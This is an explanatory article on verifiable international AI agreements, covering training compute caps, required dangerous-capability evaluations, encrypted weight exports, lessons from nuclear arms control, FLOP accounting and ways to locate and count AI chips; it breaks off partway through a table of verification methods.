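# Verifiable international agreements on AI: limits on training, required evaluations and encrypted exported weights

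## What a verifiable agreement on AI is

A verifiable international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of promises between states about how they, or companies on their territory, build and share AI models, and a way for each state to check that the others keep their promises. This checking is called verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes it broadly as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another.

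Such an agreement could contain a training cap, which is an upper limit on the calculation or data that goes into making one model. Its purpose is to keep anyone from building a model whose abilities nobody yet knows how to control or defend against. The cap works by proxy. As MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods explains, the most capable models tend to be the ones that developers train at the largest scale, though the match is imperfect. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that considers powerful AI under present conditions a threat to human survival.)

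States could also require evaluations, meaning tests for dangerous abilities, on every model above an agreed threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test that measures how far a model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the result is bad, the developer must reduce the risk, and show with further tests that it has, before releasing the model at scale.

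A third promise is to export a powerful model's weights only if they are encrypted so that approved chips alone can decrypt them. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a readable copy can run the model or remove its safeguards without further help from the developer. The encryption is meant to guard against theft and misuse after export.

States have reason to want proof of each other's compliance, because a state that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals and still suffer the accident or attack it hoped to prevent, since another state's model can cause either. When an interviewer asked US Vice President Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he answered that he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites the exchange as a reason to work on verification. Baker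 (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that weak checks deter less and also give each party a motive to cheat early in case the other does.

As of early December 2026, no agreement of this kind is in force. The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary's account of that agreement, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no limit on training and no checks.

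### Training, inference and the chips that do both

Training sets a model's weights. A computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, first on large collections of text or images and later, often, on feedback about the model's own answers. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an output from an input, as when a chatbot answers a question, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

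Training is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. An H100, a data-centre chip that the US company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twenty thousand would reach the same total in 50 days, so a limit on the total does not by itself limit how many chips a developer may own or how fast it may train a model.

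Most proposals focus on compute, meaning both the calculation and the chips that do it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons. First, frontier models require compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters of chips are physically conspicuous. Third, a state can withhold chips from someone, which it cannot easily do with data or algorithms once copies have spread. Fourth, compute can be counted. Fifth, few firms supply it, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

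The supply chain for these chips is even more concentrated further up. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Electricity, data and algorithms are harder to track than chips. Electricity has too many ordinary uses for a verifier to account for all of it, and stored data and algorithms take up almost no space.

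Verifying an agreement would still mean counting a large number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. By comparison, New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

### How arms control verifies

Hostile states have been checking each other's nuclear arms control promises for more than fifty years, and Baker reviewed how they have done it. A state first declares what it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites to count, measure and weigh what is there. Each side also watches from outside with its own satellites, radar and other sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means", and uses reports from its spies and informants.

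Declarations are useful even when a state lies, because the state has to give details that inspectors can check. If Russia reported only its total number of missiles, an inspector would have to know about many of its bases to refute the figure, but if it reports the number at each base, a visit to one base may be enough. Syria told inspectors that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. The contradiction became part of the case that Syria had tried to build a secret reactor.

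Two nuclear treaties show how the parts of a verifiable agreement work together. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which remains in force, states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the accounts with scales, radiation detectors and laboratory samples, and leave seals and cameras so they don't have to recount everything at each visit. Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other. They exchanged figures on their weapons by location, accepted a quota of visits, and promised not to obstruct each other's satellite monitoring, for example by putting nets over mobile missiles.

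A treaty can lapse even when its verification methods are sound. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no bilateral limit on strategic arms (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Russia had offered to keep the limits for a time, but the United States held out for a better agreement that would include China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

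Baker found in 2023 that the strongest widely used verification system for each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failure and had caught the few known serious attempts at cheating, though undetected violations would not appear in the record. Weaker systems have failed. The IAEA's inspections originally concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite them. In the 1990s many states accepted a stronger arrangement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask for access to nearly any location. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws a similar lesson from a wider set of treaties, and describes the power to make challenge inspections as crucial to the effectiveness of the body that polices the chemical weapons ban.

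Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspection of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones, which mattered more to them.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

Much of the comparison with nuclear agreements holds. Both kinds of agreement cover dual-use equipment. A plant can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make bomb material, and most chips that run AI models can also train them. In both cases, private companies hold much of the equipment, even a fully compliant site contains many secrets, and a verifier can start from an inventory of something physical and scarce.

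The comparison with nuclear material first fails for model weights. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, an inventory will show the loss. A model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original unchanged, and no inventory will show the theft. Counting therefore works for chips but not for models, so a promise about exported models has to rely on encryption.

Misusing a chip also leaves much less physical evidence than enriching uranium, which scatters distinctive particles that an inspector can pick up by wiping a surface with a cloth. Baker found no obvious equivalent in AI. A chip that has just finished a forbidden training run looks the same as one that has spent the month answering customers' questions, so an inspector walking through a data centre can learn what it is capable of but very little about how it has been used.

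*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms control checks rest on physical measurements, which trained experts can validate against objective standards. Two inspectors who measure a missile, for example, will agree on its length. Nobody has a comparable instrument for evaluating in advance whether an AI system will cause harm, and two experts may well disagree about what a model's test score means.

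Finally, a compute cap that stops dangerous models this year may not stop them in five years, because chips get faster and better algorithms reach a given ability with less compute. Baker and colleagues concede that no agreement is likely to hold back a particular capability permanently. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

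Baker concluded from the nuclear record, with "qualified optimism", that preparation can reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying large-scale training to ones that states have managed before. This conclusion depends heavily on the preparation, which includes developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips while protecting secrets. In 2023 these methods were mostly designs on paper.

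### The four claims a verifier must establish

Iraq's hidden programme shows that every statement in a declaration can be true while the declaration omits something important. Baker and colleagues, starting from a framework the IAEA uses, therefore separate the truth of a declaration from its completeness and divide each into two claims. A verifier who can establish all four claims knows that the inspected party has made no large forbidden use of AI chips.

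| Label | Claim to establish | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared work is described accurately | A company reports a modest training run when its chips in fact trained a larger model |
| 1.B | Declared work obeys the rule | A company truthfully reports training data that includes prohibited biological sequences, and hopes nobody looks |
| 2.A | Known data centres do nothing undeclared | A company sets aside part of a declared site for a secret run |
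| 2.B | No hidden data centres exist | A state trains a model at a site, or across many small sites, that it never reported |

Any use of chips is either declared or undeclared. So if the declared uses are real and lawful, and there are no undeclared uses at known sites or anywhere else, there is no violation.

A regime is therefore about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose a verifier has a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation of any of three claims, but a 20 percent chance of detecting a hidden data centre. A rational cheat would build the hidden data centre, and spending more on checking the other claims would not improve the odds of catching it. A cheat might also split a violation between undeclared work at known sites and work at a secret one, so that neither part exceeds the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, for example by setting the trigger for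 each part at half the level that the rule as a whole forbids.

Different promises require verifying different claims. A training cap requires all four, because showing that nobody trained a model above a given size means accounting for everything the inspected party did. If a state only wants to show how it trained one model, the verifier doesn't need to search for hidden sites. For evaluations, the verifier has to know that the tested model is the one in use, that it passed, and that no untested model is running elsewhere.

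Exports of encrypted weights fit the scheme least well. The framework is meant for computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, but a few people with one readable copy of the weights can do harm with far less. Baker and colleagues examine six broad approaches to verification and think only two, security features inside the chips and taps on the cables between them, might work at that smaller scale. The other four are physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The approaches that depend on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think the technical approaches will probably be open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress.

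Other researchers have adopted the labels, and the paper on fingerprinting data-centre traffic uses them to specify which problems it addresses. Koopmanschap and Barten instead divide the problem into three requirements for chips. All new chips must enter monitored sites, existing chips must be found, and monitored chips must not do forbidden work. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls, which would make 2.B the weakest point.

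### Proof and secrecy

To check claims about declared work, a verifier needs evidence of what the chips did. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the declarations include the weights, the training data, the training code and intermediate results of the computation. These are the most valuable things an AI company owns, and a military may guard its own versions even more closely. If an inspected party handed them over to prove compliance, its rival would have the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff", and notes that even basic facts such as a data centre's location can reveal other sensitive information.

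Disclosing where data centres are is easier than disclosing what goes on inside them, because there is a precedent. A list of data centres could serve as a list of military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. In nuclear inspections, the host could escort the visitors, control their route and check their equipment, and inspectors could measure a missile's length with a tape measure without learning its design. Inspecting a model is harder because the rule often concerns a property of the very thing the host wants to keep secret.

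The verifier also has reason to keep its test questions secret. An inspected party that sees them beforehand can prepare the model to pass them, and questions about weapons may be dangerous to circulate.

The proposed solution is to have a computer program do the inspection. Both sides read and approve the program in advance. The inspected party supplies its model and the verifier supplies its tests, each encrypted, and the program runs inside hardware that neither side can open. It outputs only a short answer, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", which is far too little data to leak a model of many gigabytes. One version uses confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that encrypts data so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Another uses a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

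How much secrecy states would have to give up depends on whether confidential computing hardware can withstand attack by a government. The UN board does not expect today's versions to be secure against every state, and Baker and colleagues also see reasons to think they can be hacked. Until that changes, negotiators have to choose between less thorough checks and revealing more secret information.

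### Checking a rule and enforcing it

Verification detects breaches of an agreement, and enforcement stops or punishes them. In nuclear practice, different bodies do these two jobs. The IAEA reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and states decide how to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat the rules of an agreement, the institution that settles disputes and penalises breaches, and the technical mechanisms as separate components. Good mechanisms cannot make up for a badly chosen rule. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier might confirm beyond doubt that a model stayed under a FLOP limit, yet the model might still be able to do what the limit was meant to prevent. One of the main subjects of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is how to turn aims into checkable claims.

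Some mechanisms would both prevent violations and verify compliance. An AI chip could be locked so that it runs only approved work, for instance by a guarantee processor, a proposed secure chip sealed in with it. The verifier would then know that no violation took place because the lock made one impossible. Encrypting exported weights already works partly this way, since a chip without the key cannot run the model.

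Hardware locks are attractive because they act quickly, without waiting for an inspector's report and a vote. But a lock triggered by mistake stops lawful work at once, whereas a false alarm from a sensor leads to a question and perhaps a visit. Whoever controls the lock also has power over the other side's AI industry, and possibly over its armed forces. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that such locks should act only when several parties approve.

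## How to write a limit on training compute or data

Before anyone can check or enforce a limit, negotiators have to write one that rival states will read the same way. They must settle which calculations count, how high to set the limit, and how to change it later.

An agreement would ideally limit what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer this too, but they point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI, that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A test after training comes too late if the aim is to keep the model from existing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, adds that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones. Compute is a cruder measure,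 but a developer can estimate it before a run starts.

### What to count

A limit on training compute first needs to define its unit, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise, but chips process them faster. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this definition counts zero FLOP for a model trained using only 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. SB 53, California's law on the largest AI models, also counts operations on whole numbers.

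Negotiators then have to decide which stages of training count. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Post-training then adapts the model with chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, which scores each of the model's attempts and uses the scores to adjust its weights. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run covers both stages, as well as large searches for good training settings if those searches change the weights. The EU's AI Act uses a cumulative total, and its explanatory text includes the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. SB 53 adds the compute used for the developer's later modifications of a model to that of the original run.

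It is harder to decide whether to count failed runs and small experiments. They contribute nothing directly to the final weights, so a rule about one model would normally leave them out. But developers use them to design the final run, and a company with unlimited experiments can get a more capable model from a limited run.

Counting rules also affect how developers behave. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes, and they want accounting standards that don't discourage responsible risk reduction. If teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests counts toward the same cap as making it more capable, a developer close to the cap has a reason to skimp on safety. The MIRI draft would let its technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, though each exemption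 would need its own definition.

### What a cap means for a model and its chips

A simple formula gives the approximate compute for training a language model:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. A developer's software divides text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

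Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a model of the same size could train on only about 2.4 trillion tokens.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues list for the model. Using all 671 billion would give a total about 18 times too high.

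Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, which can raise the 6 in the formula to about 8. A treaty has to state whether the repeated arithmetic counts. Including it makes the total easier to compare with records of what the chips did. A verifier can still use the formula to check quickly whether the model size, data and compute in a declaration are consistent.

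The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP can also be expressed as chip time. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, or 40 percent of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision, would take about 694,000 hours to reach the cap. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would take about 29 days and 10,000 chips about three days. If all of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worked at this rate, they could reach it in about two minutes. A verifier of such a low cap therefore has to account for nearly all chip time.

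### Limits on data

A compute cap limits model size and training data jointly, so a developer can increase one by reducing the other. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a model with 7 billion parameters could train on about 24 trillion tokens. A separate cap of, say, 5 trillion tokens would prohibit this. Negotiators might want a data cap because long training makes small models more capable, and small models are easy to copy and take little compute to run. A data cap alone would still let the developer train a much larger model.

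The quantity of data is hard to define, even for ordinary text. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, so their counts for the same book differ. A treaty could count bytes instead, but video takes up far more bytes than text, and a model doesn't learn proportionally more from it.

Drafters of a data cap also have to decide whether repeated passes over the same data count toward it. Training four times on one trillion tokens takes as much compute as training once on four trillion. If the cap covers only distinct data, a developer may repeat that data without limit, although each repeat improves the model less. If it covers every token processed, it is equivalent to a compute cap for a model of a given size.

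Developers can also produce synthetic data on demand, for example by having a model rewrite one document in a hundred ways. In reinforcement learning there may be no fixed dataset. The model attempts each problem many times and a program or person scores each attempt, so a thousand mathematics problems can yield millions of attempts. Counting only the problems would miss most of what the model trains on.

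The two laws and two draft treaties discussed here do not cap the amount of training data. Data is harder to track than chips, and its amount is a poor guide to its value, since a small, well-chosen collection can improve a model more than a large, carelessly chosen one. A verifier would probably have to repeat parts of the training run to check how much data was used.

Rules on the kind and source of data look more practical. For larger permitted runs, the MIRI draft requires developers to give inspectors supervised access to all the training data and use only approved methods of selecting and generating data. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. That would stop a company from having an outside firm generate its training data on computers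 the limit doesn't cover.

### Where to set the number

Existing laws and proposed treaties differ by several orders of magnitude.

| Text | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The model counts as a "frontier model" and its developer has added duties |
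| Miotti and Wasil draft | 10²¹ | Developers and users must follow safety regulations |
| Miotti and Wasil draft | 10²⁴ | States prohibit the model |
| MIRI draft | 10²² | Training needs prior approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft | 10²³ | States prohibit post-training above this level, including on models that predate the treaty |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | States prohibit the training run |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Both laws use compute thresholds to trigger duties, not to limit how much compute a developer may use. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example falls below both legal thresholds, but its training used more than six times the compute that either draft treaty would allow.

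The gap exists because the laws aim to bring the largest developers under supervision while development continues, whereas the MIRI draft aims to halt progress towards superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, and they choose a low cap because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

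The draft's cap is below what some developers had already used by 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Setting a limit below existing levels has a precedent in arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public, so the draft sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of existing models.

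Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal with permission. The developer would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model during training, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour looked worrying.

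The lower threshold also has to match what a small group could do unnoticed. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside declared facilities. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. At the rate in the earlier example, reaching 10²² FLOP would take 18 days. A small cluster could therefore train a model that requires approval without getting it, but could not quickly train a prohibited one.

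Setting any of these numbers well requires knowing how much compute today's models used, which leading companies often don't publish. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies already know the figures and could release them immediately.

### How to revise the number

The Miotti and Wasil draft calls for a conference in Geneva one year after the treaty takes effect, and at least once a year afterwards, to review its ban threshold. An annual meeting gives governments time to consult, but a technical advance could make the threshold obsolete within weeks.

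Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change a threshold for thirty days if waiting would pose a security risk. Extending the change would require approval from the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, either of which could veto it. The veto protects both states from an official who tightens the rules without their consent, but it also lets a state that benefits from an outdated limit restore that limit by vetoing the change.

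Negotiators could avoid this by making the reduction automatic. A treaty might divide the cap by three every year unless both sides agreed to suspend the cut, so a deadlock would tighten the limit. The schedule could turn out too strict or too lax, but neither side could block it alone.

The domestic laws leave more discretion to the authorities. In the EU, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold and can also apply the stricter duties to a model below it. In California, a state agency recommends changes to the definition and the legislature decides. Two rival states are unlikely to give an official they share that much discretion.

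### What a compute cap can miss

Better algorithms are the most persistent problem. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years and less than 10²² in a little over four. A developer could then reach it without permission, on 16 H100s in about a week.

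Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Repeatedly lowering the cap would compensate for a while, but the verifier would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

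The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover better methods of training general-purpose models, methods of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this work into research that may continue under monitoring and research that states must ban. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. The commentary cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers discovered it.

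This would be a large intrusion into science, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think states could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument has weakened as AI takes over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, discusses an outside assessment that attributed 80 percent of the past year's research acceleration at the US company Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after accounting for the extra compute the company gave its researchers. Even if the lower estimate is right, interviews with human researchers would not reveal everything, so the verifier would also need to know what the company's AI systems were doing.

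#### Compute outside the main run

A cap on pre-training alone would miss a growing part of development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrated on pre-training but warned that agreements might later have to cover post-training and inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6. If a model generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 FLOP, so a rule that counted only the compute used to adjust weights would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

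The agreement can fix this by counting all the compute that produces training examples or scores. But even a complete count of training compute leaves out long inference, in which a finished model works on a problem for minutes or hours before answering. Longer inference can make a model more capable without changing its weights. A low training cap limits the underlying model's capability, but if existing models are already dangerous when they run for long enough, the agreement has to cover inference too. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to act before such models exist, since checking what people use a model for is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

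#### Learning from another model

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token generates one trillion tokens of training text. This takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on that text takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, so a count that excludes generating the text leaves out more than four-fifths of the total.

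Counting the compute used to generate the training data, as the EU's explanatory text does, still leaves out the compute spent earlier on training the stronger model that generated it. Counting that as well would be impractical, partly because so much text on the internet now comes from AI models. A cap reduces the problem indirectly, because if nobody trains stronger models, there are no stronger outputs to copy. AI Futures Project applies this argument to limits in the United States alone, saying that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil from. Developers could still distil the abilities of existing models into new ones.

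#### Splitting a run

A developer could also get around a cap by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. It might train a model up to the limit, rename it and continue, or train parts at different sites and combine them. The MIRI draft applies its thresholds to individual runs, so negotiators should add that all runs contributing to the same weights count together. SB 53 already adds the compute a developer uses for later changes to the original total.

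The developer can still hide the connection between the parts. Seferis and Fist studied how a cloud provider might notice a customer splitting or altering its work to avoid regulation, and concluded in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that detection is likely feasible. But a cloud provider can observe its own machines, while a treaty verifier may have to check a state that controls both the machines and their records.

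Sites also have to be quite small for a verifier to ignore them safely. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a data centre with 5,000 chips that could join others in a large covert run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second per chip, this data centre could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days by itself. Under a treaty with a much higher cap, a verifier could ignore such a site if it worked in isolation, but not if it could share a run with others.

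### Limiting the share of compute spent on improving AI

A company can obey a cap on every training run and still use its remaining chips to search for better algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that this would build up a "software overhang", a stock of improvements found but not yet used in a large run. AI abilities might then jump when the company received permission for such a run, and a rival might steal the improvements in the meantime.

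The alternative is to limit the share of a company's total compute used to make AI more capable, including compute for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. Lifland gives 10 percent as an example cap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could report this share and how an outside auditor could check it. "Pacing" here means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. All three write mainly about companies, but states could put the same rule into an agreement.

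The company first logs every job on its chips and the chip-hours each one uses. For research jobs, it records the owner, which chips were used and when, the code and data, and the AI agent that started the job, if any. For inference, it records the customer or employee account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output goes back into training. It also keeps the inference transcripts, unless it has promised a customer not to.

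Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit. It then uses AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Finally, the company estimates how much of its compute was idle, such as spare machines and chips waiting for installation.

It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, in which projects with more compute are more likely to appear. The sample makes it risky to relabel a large capabilities project as something else. Dean and Larsen want false reports to have legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later moving to financial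 disclosures or dedicated regulation.

In their illustration, capabilities work takes 66 percent of a company's compute before the limit and 20 percent afterwards, while serving customers rises to 51 percent. The company can therefore still use its chips and earn income. A limit on individual training runs, by contrast, gives no guidance on how to use the remaining chips.

Finally, an independent auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, but this is a projection, since no company has yet used the system under those conditions. An error of that size matters a good deal when the cap is low. If it means 6 percent of total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent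 for capabilities work might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than it declared.

Anthropic took a first step in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it proposed reporting how it allocates compute and said it planned to give outside evaluators extensive access. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

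Giving an outside auditor access to a developer doesn't guarantee that other governments could judge the evidence for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it freely published its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. A rival state would have to trust the auditor or send one of its own.

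#### The boundary of capabilities work

The classification is more open to dispute than a count of FLOP. Research on making a model follow instructions, for instance, may make it both safer and more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let useful research escape the limit. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to make exceptions for safety work and outside access to models. They would drop some of the narrower exceptions if experts could not agree on how to apply them.

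AI Futures Project earlier suggested avoiding the distinction. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company could still use the safety research share for capabilities research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models for fear of revealing how those models work.

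#### A share or a fixed amount

A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities allows more compute for that purpose as the total grows. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If its total compute also quadrupled each year, and it cut the share used for capabilities from 66 to 15 percent, the amount used for capabilities would return to its old level in about 13 months.

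The immediate effect could still be large. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With labour unchanged, cutting research compute from 66 to 15 percent of the total would roughly halve the rate of progress. The slowdown would be greater if the cut also reduced how much research AI systems did.

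Larsen and Dean (2026), in a post with the same title as their proposal, estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by about a year. They expect this not to be enough by itself and want governments to use the time to build a more lasting system. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

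*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on total research compute instead. In an international agreement, the choice between a fixed cap and a percentage limit is political as well as technical. If one country's companies have ten times as much compute as another's, an equal percentage limit lets them do ten times as much research. The country with less compute may refuse those terms, and the one with more may refuse a fixed cap because it would remove its advantage.

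## How to find and count the chips

Every other check depends on knowing where the chips are, because a state could pass all its inspections and still train whatever models it wants on undeclared chips. A limit on the share of compute used for research also can't be verified without knowing the true total.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that the agreement must control any group of chips large enough to break it. For each of their three requirements, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the facility size below which a measure stops working. They judge two of the requirements technically feasible. The parties can track new chips because so few plants make them, and could halt production if tracking failed. The parties can also keep monitored chips within the rules, if necessary by cutting power to a site they cannot verify. The third requirement, finding existing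 chips that someone has hidden, has no such fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search works down to sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents and gets much harder below that.

Their judgement covers only engineering, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. They also compared eight proposals for agreements or verification, and found that the proposals mostly address chips already under monitoring. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, but only three provide for inspections of chip plants, and two include no way to find hidden chips.

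One of the eight is an earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which describes ten methods and groups them by the cooperation they require.

| Method | Cooperation required | What the verifier looks for | How a cheat might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | None | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Underground sites, concealed cooling |
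| Whistleblowers | None | Reports from staff, contractors or neighbours | Secrecy, very few staff |
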